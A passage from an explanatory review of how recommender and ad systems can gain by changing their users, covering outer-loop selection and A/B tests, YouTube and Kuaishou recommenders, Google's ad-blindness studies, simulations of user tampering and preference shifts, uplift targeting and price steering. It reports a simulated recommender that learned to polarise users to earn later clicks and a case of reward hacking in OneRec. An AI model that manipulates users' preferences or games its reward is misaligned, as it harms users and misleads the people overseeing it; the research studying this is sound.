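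The researchers also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperated then raised the score of the rival that arrived next, instead of its own. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20% at times. No Q-learning run with swapping ended mostly cooperating.

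### A simulated news site

A third experiment put the same outer loop into a simple model of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. One user arrives at each step, and users of types more loyal to the site arrive more often. A small neural network estimates which article the user will click and puts one type of article at the top. The user then clicks according to their interests.

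The top article changes the loyalty of the type of user who sees it, up or down, in proportion to their interest in the article. It also increases their interest in articles of that type by a fixed amount, at the expense of their other interests. The experiment tested whether selection among recommenders makes users change more. It could not test whether news changes people at all, because Krueger and colleagues wrote both effects into the model.

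The experiment used 20 learners, each on its own copy of the site, with the same initial users on every copy. Every 10 steps, selection replaced the learners that predicted clicks least accurately with copies of the most accurate ones. A comparison group of 20 learners had no selection. Both conditions were repeated in 20 trials with matched random starting points.

With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests moved further in total. Users changed without selection too, and the site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

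A more accurate recommender puts more appealing articles at the top and so changes users' loyalty more. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners with the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, learners under selection caused less change than the others, but above 60% they caused more change in both the mix of users and their interests. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive that selection reveals.

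Context swapping did not work here. It had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far users changed when combined with selection, and it mainly made learning harder without selection. Each copy of the site develops its own audience, so a recommender that suits one copy may work poorly on the next.

The researchers call the model an extremely crude representation of reality. Their results also held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests. The experiment shows that selection on accuracy can amplify changes in users when recommendations affect them as the model assumes, but it does not estimate the effect on a real site.

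### Who visits, and what visitors want

Machine-learning researchers would call a change in who visits the news site "covariate shift" and a change in what the same types of user click on "concept shift". Krueger and colleagues measured covariate shift by comparing the proportions of user types over time, and concept shift by comparing the direction of each type's interests.

A system can gain a great deal from audience change alone. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models sessions that continue until the user dislikes a recommendation and leaves. The system cannot observe which type of user it is serving. The paper's example has two equally common types of user and two categories of content. Type 1 users like category A with probability 95% and category B with probability 79%. Type 2 users like category A with probability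 10% and category B with probability 81%.

The myopic policy always recommends B, which on average pleases 80% of newcomers, against 52.5% for A. The policy that maximises total likes over the session always recommends A:

| Policy | Expected likes, type 1 | Expected likes, type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (myopic) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Always A (far-sighted) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |

The far-sighted policy more than doubles the average by keeping type 1 users for a long time and losing nine in ten type 2 users at the first recommendation. No user's tastes change. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the quantity being maximised social welfare because they count each like as a benefit to a user. They prove that the far-sighted policy's advantage over the myopic one can be arbitrarily large.

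Changing its audience can also cost a site money. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* uses three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with about 10 million people in all, and finds that people actively avoided Yahoo after seeing intrusive ads there. That loss would show up in a system's score if the score were total clicks over the following months, but not if it were clicks per visit.

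### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

Large companies have used objectives that cover more than one click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that Google trained this way and ran on YouTube. It was one of many candidate generators, which pick videos from a stock of millions for a separate model to rank. The reward for a video depended on user activity and was zero if the user did not click it. Training summed these rewards over the next 4–10 hours, so a video could get credit for what the user watched later that day.

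The system learned from logs, most of which came from other recommenders. Those logs over-represent the videos that the older systems tended to show. To compensate, Chen's team weighted each record by the ratio π/β, where π is the new system's probability of choosing the video and β is the estimated probability under the systems that produced the log. They also devised a version for pages that show many videos at once. Once a video is likely enough to appear somewhere on the page, this version stops raising its probability, which leaves more probability for other videos.

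The paper's best-known result is a 0.85% rise in viewing time, from a live experiment that compared the page version of the correction with the ordinary one. Both arms used the same reward function, so the figure measures the benefit of a better correction for recommending a whole page. It doesn't show that counting later rewards beats counting one click, let alone that YouTube gained by changing its viewers. Chen and colleagues ran the experiments one after another, adding each successful change to the baseline for the next, and they warn against comparing later tests with earlier systems.

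Their interpretation of the results also shows that engagement is only loosely related to what viewers want. When an earlier test introduced the ordinary correction, the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53% without a significant change in viewing time, and they took this as a sign of greater enjoyment. In the test that raised viewing time by 0.85%, the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, and they took the longer viewing time as a sign of a better experience.

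The paper shows that a deployed recommender had a reward that could reveal an incentive to change users over a few hours. A video that puts someone in the mood for more music that evening would get credit for the music that follows, but the reward would mostly leave out the effects of a taste that develops over several weeks.

The correction imposes a further limit because it reweights only the choice of the current video. Chen and colleagues leave out the ratios for later choices to keep the estimates stable. A video therefore gets credit for what happened when the older systems chose the videos after it. A video that has good results only if the new system follows it with different videos would get too little credit at first.

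*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) continues this line of work with a retrieval system that also maximises a discounted sum of rewards and learns entirely from trajectories that another policy generated. Its off-policy correction multiplies the probability ratios for several successive choices, so training can account more fully for how a different series of recommendations would play out.

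### Generative recommenders and retention

A system trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily count later rewards. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has replaced part of its chain of retrieval and ranking models with OneRec, a single model that generates short codes standing for videos. According to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model first learns to predict which videos come next in users' records, and reinforcement learning then steers it towards videos with higher scores.

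For this second stage, the team randomly selects 1% of the users in its training data and has the model generate 512 videos for each. A separate reward model gives each video a "P-Score", a learned blend of the probabilities that the user will click, like, watch at length and so on. Training raises the probability of videos that score above the average for that user's group and lowers the rest. The score doesn't include what the user does on later visits, so the learner is myopic by the definition used here, although its reward includes more than clicks.

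Such a learner can also raise its score without changing users, by exploiting errors in the reward model. In one test the team rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view the video. Training on the current model's own output raised this prediction by 5.6% compared with training on output from the earlier, pre-trained model, but raised time spent in the app by only 0.04%. The team attributes the gap to slight "reward hacking", meaning the model improved the score without achieving what the score was for.

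Kuaishou considers longer-run results when it decides what to launch. *OneRec Technical Report* describes a one-week trial on 5% of traffic in the company's two main apps. The version that used the reward model to choose among generated videos increased time spent in the two apps by 0.54% and 1.24%. It also increased seven-day lifetime, which the company treats as a crucial indicator of users' experience, by 0.05% and 0.08%. After the trial, Kuaishou expanded OneRec to about a quarter of all requests.

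Kuaishou has kept developing this family of models. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2025 report on OneRec-V2 and a 2026 paper on OneMall, a version for the company's online shopping business.

Some researchers have made longer-run outcomes the learner's target. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) concerns the value of a continuing relationship between a user and an author, and builds on earlier work on reinforcing user retention in a short-video app. This kind of objective would make the learner take into account outcomes well beyond one video. If a recommendation creates a new interest that brings someone back next week, it could earn credit for the return, as could a recommendation that served an old interest well.

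### A/B tests as an outer loop

A/B tests are randomised comparisons between versions of a system. A company that repeatedly launches the winners does much the same as the outer loop in the experiments above. The versions are the learners, the length of the test is the interval, and the launch replaces the losing version with a copy of the winning one. Even if each version learns only from immediate reactions, as OneRec does, selection may still favour one that changes its users in a profitable way.

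This works because users normally stay with the same version throughout a test. Suppose two versions predict tonight's clicks equally well, but one happens to make its users more interested in long series. By the end of the week, those users spend more time in the app. The company sees the higher average and launches that version, perhaps without learning what caused the difference.

The test can have this effect even if the version under test learns almost nothing from the users it has changed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the test group was so small that nearly all the training data came from users of the existing system, but the comparison of viewing time still used the test group's own behaviour.

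The practical effect depends on how strong the selection is. In the dilemma test, population-based training needed large populations and short intervals to produce cooperation. A company can test far fewer versions and must wait days or months for each result. Its staff also look at many measures and can reject the version that scores best in a test. But a very large platform can detect tiny differences. According to *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou counts a gain of 0.01% in seven-day lifetime as statistically significant.

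A short test also misses changes that take longer than the test to develop. The Google paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) distinguishes the effect during an experiment from the final effect, after the company has launched the product and users have changed their behaviour in response. It presents a way to measure the difference for search ads.

### Google's experiments on willingness to click

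People can learn to ignore ads, or learn that ads are worth looking at. Google's researchers call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why an ordinary A/B test cannot isolate them, even if it runs for months. The immediate effect of showing different ads is much larger than the learned change in users, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system.

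Their solution was to compare people who see the same ads today but have seen different ads in the past. With invented click rates per ad, the comparison looks like this:

| Ads over the past three months | Usual number today | More ads today |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| More ads | 4.5% | 3.6% |

An ordinary test at the end of three months compares 5.0% with 3.6%, which mixes the effect of today's ads with the effect of past ads. Comparing the rates within either column isolates the effect of past ads, which in this example cut the click rate by a tenth.

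The researchers obtained the left-hand column from a post-period, in which both groups receive the same treatment after the test ends. For the right-hand column, they drew a new random sample each day from a large pool of users who normally saw the usual ads, and gave that sample the new treatment for one day. They compared each sample with the group that had received the new treatment throughout, which let them follow the change as it happened. Google identifies users in these tests by cookies, small files in the browser, so the team called the daily samples a cookie-day experiment.

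Drawing new users every day works on the same principle as context swapping. A version can't benefit from changes it made in yesterday's users if it gets different users today. A company that chose between versions using only these daily samples would remove most of this reward for changing users, provided that each version served a small enough share of users. Google instead wanted to measure the reward and take it into account.

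Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number of ads or the way the system ranked them. Users' willingness to click shifted gradually and then levelled off, at about the same speed for all ten changes. Seeing ads that were good on average made a group more willing to click on later ones, and seeing poor ads made it less willing.

So the measured incentive favoured fewer ads. A short test can suggest the opposite. In the invented figures, raising the number of ads per page from 2 to 2.6 first increases clicks per 100 pages from 10 to 10.4, but after three months they fall to about 9.4. Greg Linden's blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) explains that showing more ads means including worse ones from further down the list, and over time people look at ads less, click on them less and return less often.

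Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing the ranking function in its ad auction to include the long-term effect of showing an ad, which gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. They also used their models of users' reactions to define a long-term objective for judging other experiments.

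This is a documented case of a company measuring how its system changes users and then optimising for the change. Making the system myopic would have removed the incentive, but it would also have led to more ads and worse ones. Whether the incentive helps or harms users depends on the objective and the setting. A search engine that sells clicks gains when people trust its ads, but a video feed scored on viewing time may not gain from a change that its users would welcome.

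The measurements describe groups, so a lower average could partly reflect which users or cookies remained in the experiment. The researchers thought long-lived cookies were unlikely to have biased the results, because ad quality predicted them so well and other checks gave consistent results. Tests that randomise users also cannot show how advertisers respond. Finally, willingness to click is a behaviour, and it may have changed because people learned how useful Google's ads tend to be, without any change in what they wanted to buy.

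## What happens in simulations where recommendations change preferences?

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so it is hard to tell whether a recommender has changed them. In a simulation, researchers program both the users and the recommender, so they can track every change in preferences. They also have to choose a rule for how content affects users. Krueger and colleagues, for example, made each top article increase readers' interest in articles of the same type. Later simulations use other rules and other learning algorithms, and comparing them shows which findings depend on the rule.

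### Alice, Bob and a hidden variable

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both have seen the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

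A causal influence diagram with only recommendations, recorded behaviour and reward cannot represent this difference. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests that the records miss. One arrow runs from the previous recommendation to θ, and another from θ to the user's next click. The hidden interests can therefore carry an instrumental control incentive, like the influenced opinions in Everitt and colleagues' diagram.

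User tampering is their term for a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect users' hidden interests and would gain expected reward by doing so. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' interests.

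This second definition covers more than intentional tampering. Suppose watching chess videos makes people like chess, and a myopic system learns to show chess to anyone who has already seen several chess videos. Without this effect, it might have learned to show those people something else. The system would then count as exploiting user tampering, even though it only responds to tastes that have already changed.

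### Polarising users to earn later clicks

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each user receives 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The hidden interests are the user's probabilities of clicking on each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
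| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the probability that they will click on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 75%. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts, and no post changes centrist users. The rule is based partly on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their version greatly simplified.

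The recommender uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999 and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. The researchers chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The deep-learning version common in industry might instead settle on a good policy that does no tampering.

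The trained system's recommendations to left-wing users had three phases. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses indicated what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the reverse, and the centrist user got recommendations that matched their initial preferences. The same phases appeared when the researchers tested the system on four kinds of user not included in training.

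An example with an invented polarisation factor of 1.1 shows why this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user one right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 expected clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 44%, a gain of 0.04. These gains outweigh the loss after eight such posts, so showing the right-wing post is worthwhile early in the session but not near the end. A myopic learner's objective would include only the loss.

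Kasirzadeh and Evans report what the system recommended and how many clicks it earned, but not how much users changed. With the 75% limit, the strong left user could go from clicking on 40% of left-wing posts to at most 75%. The paper uses "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but this would be a change in behaviour, since the simulated users have no political views apart from their click probabilities.

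The researchers also tried a crude policy that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. It got a similar number of clicks. This worries them because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that deliberately polarising users added few clicks, but the comparison is imperfect because about three of the crude policy's ten random posts would come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident.

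### Preferences that follow the feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation around the worry that recommenders gain by making users more predictable. Stuart Russell is one of the co-authors. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. A user with preference u chooses item x from a page of recommendations with probability proportional to

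(share of x on the page) × exp(β · x·u)

where x·u is the engagement. The number β measures how predictable the user is, since a higher β makes the user pick well-matched items more reliably. The researchers let β vary around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users start at around 130°. A system that can move them to 270° will have users who nearly always choose what suits them.

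After seeing a page, simulated users expect future pages to contain even more of that page's most common items. They then tend to adopt preferences that such pages would satisfy. This rule for changing preferences adapts an economic theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and colleagues. It weights engagement under the user's present preferences at 0.9 and engagement under the new ones at 0.1.

The team used the same reinforcement learning method to train a myopic recommender, with a discount factor of 0, and a long-horizon one, with a discount factor of 0.99. The long-horizon recommender concentrated users' preferences in one small region, far from where they began. Its total engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, most users drifted towards the other peak.

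The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences as a side effect of choosing pages for immediate engagement. Training the long-horizon recommender on later rewards shifted them further. Both results depend on the simulated world the researchers built. They say they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that real settings may not have this property.

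### Safe shifts and a penalty

A system could replace all of a user's preferences and still score very well on engagement, as long as the user liked the result. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare what happens to users with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. One baseline is that preferences stay as they were at the start. The other is the change that would occur under a random recommender, which they call a "natural" preference shift and use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Whether either baseline is the right standard is a separate, ethical question.

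The distance from a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe]

summed over time, where x is the item the user chose, u is their actual preference and u_safe is the preference they would have had under the baseline. Take a user who starts at 130°, moves to 270° and chooses an item at 270°. The engagement is 1, but by the user's initial preferences the same item would score cos 140° = −0.77. That single choice adds 1.77 to the distance.

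To penalise this, the researchers train a recommender on the sum of three scores for each chosen item: one by the user's current preferences, one by the initial preferences and one by the natural preferences. All three have equal weight. These were the average totals:

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
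| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the ordinary long-horizon recommender would have got almost nothing from the items they chose, judged by their original preferences. The penalty reversed this. The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below the unpenalised long-horizon result and 8% below the ordinary myopic one. Either loss would matter to a company that depends on engagement. The penalised training was designed to produce high scores in the last two columns, so those scores show that the training worked, but not whether users would be better off.

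The penalty is biased towards caution because it applies to any change outside the two baselines, including a new interest that the user would welcome. A system that optimised only the first baseline would favour recommendations that keep people as they are.

### Learning the users from their past choices

A real company could not look up its users' preferences to calculate the penalty. Carroll and colleagues propose to infer them from logs of what people saw and chose. Their neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability for each possible preference u. The choice rule then turns these into a prediction:

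P(choice | page, history) = Σ P(choice | u, page) · P(u | history)

with the sum running over all u. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made become likely. The network never sees a preference, but it has to learn how preferences move in order to predict the choices well.

The trained network can then stand in for users when the company considers a new recommender. The new recommender proposes a page, the network simulates a choice, and both go into the history for the next round. By repeating this many times, the company can estimate, before anyone uses the new system, how preferences would develop.

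After training on 7,500 simulated histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule. A recommender trained with the penalty, entirely on these imitation users, scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures when the researchers tested it on the "true" users. One trained on the true users scored 16.05.

The estimates were less reliable for the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the one that most needed checking. The network estimated its score by initial preferences at 1.28, when it was really −0.08, and its score by natural preferences at 2.05, when it was really −1.09. The estimates still ranked the unpenalised systems below the penalised ones, but understated the damage. The training histories came from recommenders that mostly chose pages at random, so none closely resembled those of a system that steers users steadily in one direction.

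The method also needs the choice rule to be roughly correct. A moderately wrong β did little harm, but larger errors gave worse results. A bad choice rule tends to predict choices poorly, which a company could detect. But different preferences can sometimes lead to the same choices, and then the company can't tell them apart however much choice data it has.

### Narrower choices without an incentive

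Most recommenders learn from past behaviour and have no long-run target. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of use of eight such systems, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm. Each system retrained every month on the choices users had made so far. The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the system's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the user picks from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often chosen before and 20% items that are new to them.

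The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a single item dominates. For example, the coefficient is 0 for someone who plays four artists five times each, and 0.6 for someone who plays one artist 17 times and three others once each.

Earlier studies had reported that recommendations make each person's consumption more diverse but collective consumption less diverse. Comparing results across adoption rates at the end of the two years partly reproduced this pattern. When users relied more on recommendations, individual diversity was clearly higher on Last.fm, but the effect was weaker on Amazon. Collective purchases on Amazon generally became more concentrated. With SpectralCF, one of the eight systems, the collective coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95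 when everybody did.

Over time, however, individual diversity fell with all eight systems, on both sites and at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop. But diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where users ignore the recommender, so the recommender is probably not the only cause. When people choose for themselves in this model, four-fifths of their options are items that are already popular or familiar, which could narrow their habits even without recommendations.

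Other effects varied with the system and the data. On Amazon, full adoption of any of three systems, including SpectralCF, more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most 15%, and it fell slightly under ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already chose. SpectralCF's listeners on Last.fm also spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, so some of the apparent gains in diversity did not come from exploration.

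These are changes in behaviour. The simulation has no separate variable for what users want. None of the eight systems received any reward for changing users.

### Users who click less when they feel themselves drifting

The simulations so far treat users as passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, let them push back. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1. After a click, the new opinion is

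α · (original opinion) + β · (neighbours' average opinion) + (1 − α − β) · (recommendation)

and without a click the recommendation drops out, leaving the other two terms with their weights scaled up to sum to 1. (Here β is the weight of social influence.) A passive user clicks with a fixed probability. A reactive user checks after each step whether their opinion has moved too far from the original, and if so divides their probability of clicking by a constant.

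Mollabagher and Naghizadeh analyse a platform that always recommends the same thing and has one reactive user among passive users who always click. If constant clicking would move the reactive user beyond their tolerance, their probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run. The platform then stops influencing them directly, but their neighbours still click and pass on some of its influence.

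Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, everyone starts at −1 and the platform recommends 1. Passive users who always click end up at about 0.11. The reactive user ends up at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.11, or about −0.78, which is about 80% less drift, but no longer clicks. If each click is worth 1, and the user gives weight λ to clicking and 1 − λ to keeping their opinion, reacting is the better long-run policy in this example when λ is below about 0.47.

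The diagram still has a path from recommendations through opinions to clicks, but shifting these users' opinions loses clicks, so a far-sighted system would have an incentive to leave those opinions near where they started. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh did not train such a system, but they tested a platform that tries a new recommendation every five steps and otherwise repeats the one with the best click rate. This platform could find content closer to users' opinions, which gave the reactive user less reason to withdraw.

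### Which findings survive a change of assumptions

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows posts in the order it does because of their rule for polarisation. If opposing posts made people more moderate, showing them would lose clicks both now and later, so the same learner would have no incentive to do it. If instead posts from a user's own side strengthened their taste for that side, a system that had identified a user as left-wing would show left-wing posts, which are best for both immediate and later clicks. This could polarise the user just as much, but it would not count as exploitation under the paper's definition, because the system would have made the same choices if posts changed nobody.

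How well myopic training protects users also depends on the simulation's rule for how preferences change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a myopic system that knew a user's side would never show an opposing post, so it would polarise no one. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic system still changed its users' preferences. Myopic training therefore prevents such changes only where the post most likely to be clicked is harmless.

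The simulations best support a conditional claim: if influencing users raises later engagement, a learner can discover that influence and use it. Two reinforcement learning methods did so in simulated worlds with different rules for how users respond. Both had an easy task, with only three sources or six kinds of page to choose from and strong, regular effects on users. Learning to influence users would be much harder on a platform with millions of items and weak effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation shows little about how tampering would appear in practice, and suggest testing longer sessions, deep Q-learning and users who also change for reasons outside the platform.

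The size of an effect does not carry over from one simulation to another, because the modeller sets how strongly users respond. The rule for how users choose among items can also matter. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zeng and colleagues in which switching from one standard choice model to another significantly changed the predicted diversity. Fitting the simulated users to real logs, as Carroll and colleagues propose, would replace some of the modeller's guesses with data. A company could then check predicted clicks against actual clicks, but it could not check predicted preferences the same way, because it has no record of users' actual preferences.

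## How do age, browser and other attributes decide who is influenced?

An ad system can use a visitor's age, which it cannot change, or a clue to age such as the browser, to decide who sees an ad that does change people. Suppose the teaser from the earlier two-ad illustration makes only young visitors curious. It earns 0.24 from a young visitor and 0.16 from an old one, while the plain ad earns 0.20 from either. A system that can detect only the browser earns the most by showing the teaser to users of browser X and the plain ad to everyone else. Nearly three-quarters of browser X users are young, so the teaser earns an average of 0.218 from this group. In every 100 visitors, 50 are young. Of these, 40 use browser X, so they see the teaser and become more curious about the game, while the other ten use a different browser and see the plain ad.

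### Stand-ins for hidden traits

Many traits that make people easy to influence, such as gullibility, loneliness or a shortage of money, never appear in a platform's records because few people report them. A system can still select people with these traits by using recorded attributes that tend to accompany them. Removing one of those attributes often leaves others that the system can use in the same way.

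Facebook's Lookalike tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, the company introduced a "Special Ad" version that did not use age or sex. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared the two tools. When the original list contained people aged 18–24, the resulting audiences had an average age of 21.9. When it contained people aged 65 and over, the average was between 57 and 63. The Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed in the older groups, but they followed the age of the original list almost as closely as the Lookalike audiences.

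Advertisers can also select users by age directly. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) reports that clickbait and deceptive ads were shown disproportionately to older users, partly because the advertisers behind them targeted older audiences more often than advertisers of neutral ads did. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that older people may be more susceptible to such content.

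Ad companies often track browsers rather than people. A cookie identifies the browser that stores it, so someone who uses one browser at work and another at home looks like two people, and a family that shares a tablet looks like one. *Estimating The Effect Of Online Display Advertising On Browser Conversion* (Stitelman, Dalessandro and colleagues, 2011) therefore counts the "browsers" that visit a website after displaying an ad.

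Newer identifiers are meant to link one person's browsers and devices. They may be based on a scrambled version of the visitor's login email address. If the visitor has not logged in, the ad company guesses who they are from the internet address, screen resolution, browser and similar signals. *A Longitudinal Study of Extended User IDs in the Online Advertising Ecosystem* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 145 million ad-auction requests from 616,539 websites. The share of sites that sent at least one such identifier rose from 28.92% in January 2022 to 83.76% in May 2025.

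The guesses can be poor. All the visits in the data came from a crawler that openly identified itself as a bot, but only one of the 18 main identity providers consistently recognised it as one. Many of the others regularly gave a single visitor several identities. An ad meant for a person who is easy to persuade may therefore reach someone else with a similar device.

### Clicks, purchases and uplift

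Uplift is the difference an ad makes to a person's chance of acting, compared with not showing it. For people with attributes x, the uplift in purchases is

P(buy | ad, x) − P(buy | no ad, x)

This difference measures the ad's effect if users were randomly assigned to see the ad or not. Otherwise, x has to include everything that affected both who saw the ad and who bought the product.

The following invented figures show why the choice of objective matters:

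| Group | Clicks on the ad | Buys with the ad | Buys without the ad | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2 percentage points |

When 1,000 people in group A see the ad, there are 100 clicks and 50 purchases, but all the purchases would have happened anyway. When 1,000 people in group B see it, there are 20 clicks and 30 purchases, 20 of them because of the ad. A system that maximises either clicks or purchases by people who saw the ad will show it to group A. A system that maximises uplift, the number of extra purchases the ad causes, will show it to group B.

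Paying for uplift rewards a system for changing what people do. A click maximiser can do well by finding people who already like the product, but an uplift maximiser gains nothing from people who would have acted the same way without the ad. The system can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on any belief or desire that lies between the ad and the purchase in a causal diagram. It also meets the earlier test for intention, because it would not choose the same ad if the ad left the person's behaviour unchanged. The change may be welcome, as when an ad tells someone that a nearby shop stocks the part they need. Uplift measures only the change in behaviour, so it does not show whether the ad gave someone useful information, created a new desire or put pressure on them at a weak moment.

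A system can also raise uplift by making people less likely to buy without an ad. Suppose the ads offer discounts and customers learn to wait for them. If the share of group B who buy without seeing an ad falls from 1% to zero, and the share who buy after seeing one stays at 3%, uplift rises from 2 to 3 percentage points although nobody buys more.

Stitelman and colleagues estimated uplift for a large fast-food chain, counting visits to its website instead of purchases:

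| Audience | Extra visitors per 100,000 ads | Visits with the ad relative to visits without it |
|---|---|---|
| Past visitors to the site | 400 | 1.1 times |
| Likely new customers, selected by a model | 280 | 1.5 times |
| General public, excluding past visitors | 200 | 2.4 times |

The first ratio implies that about nine in ten of the visits by past visitors would have happened without the ad. Past visitors still had the largest estimated uplift per ad, so showing ads to the people most likely to respond can sometimes mean showing them to the people they influence most. Only the estimate for likely new customers was clearly different from zero. The data came from an ordinary campaign without random assignment, and three of the four authors worked for an advertising firm. The results depend on whether the authors recorded every important factor that affected both who saw the ads and who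 visited the site.

Changing an ad campaign's objective can alter who sees the ad, even without a measure of uplift. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a US state agency that wanted to reach men and women equally with ads about help for small businesses. For 31 weeks in 2024, the agency ran two Google Search campaigns whose settings differed only in the objective. Users whom Google labelled male received 55.0% of the ad views with a known gender label when the objective was clicks, and 48.6% when it was conversions, which here meant a further click on a useful link within the agency's website.

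Users labelled male clicked on the ad at a higher rate, but those labelled female were slightly more likely to reach the second click. These differences may explain the skew, but Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate its cause from outside Google. Neither campaign measured uplift, because neither had a comparison group that saw no ad.

### Prices and search results that depend on the device

Online shops can treat people differently by changing prices or the order of search results. Putting expensive products near the top is called price steering. The travel site Orbitz once ranked more expensive hotels higher for Mac users, and dropped the practice after a month.

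In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues tested 16 shopping and travel sites. They sent the same searches at the same moment from simulated users who differed in one feature, such as browser, operating system or account status. Each test also included an exact duplicate of one of those users. Any difference between the results for the two identical users was noise, so the researchers counted only larger differences as personalisation.

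Most of these tests found no steering or price discrimination. The exceptions included:

- On Cheaptickets, users who had logged in saw prices that were $12 lower on average for about 5% of hotels. Orbitz, run by the same company, did much the same.
- On Travelocity, users of Apple mobile devices saw prices about $15 lower for about 5% of hotels.
- On Home Depot, mobile users saw more expensive products near the top of the results. Android users also paid slightly more for about 6% of products, by an average of 41 cents.

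The Home Depot results may come from separate versions of the site for phones and computers, not from an algorithm designed to steer people.

Expedia and Hotels.com were running A/B tests that used a number in a cookie to assign each user to one of three groups, regardless of age, income or browser. On Expedia, two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. A simulated user who deleted their cookies after every search kept moving between groups at random. If the company then adopted whichever version earned most, the test would act as an outer loop of the kind described earlier, even though chance determined each user's group.

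The study recorded what the sites displayed but not what people bought. It therefore shows how a device or cookie can determine whom the sites try to influence, but not how well those attempts work.

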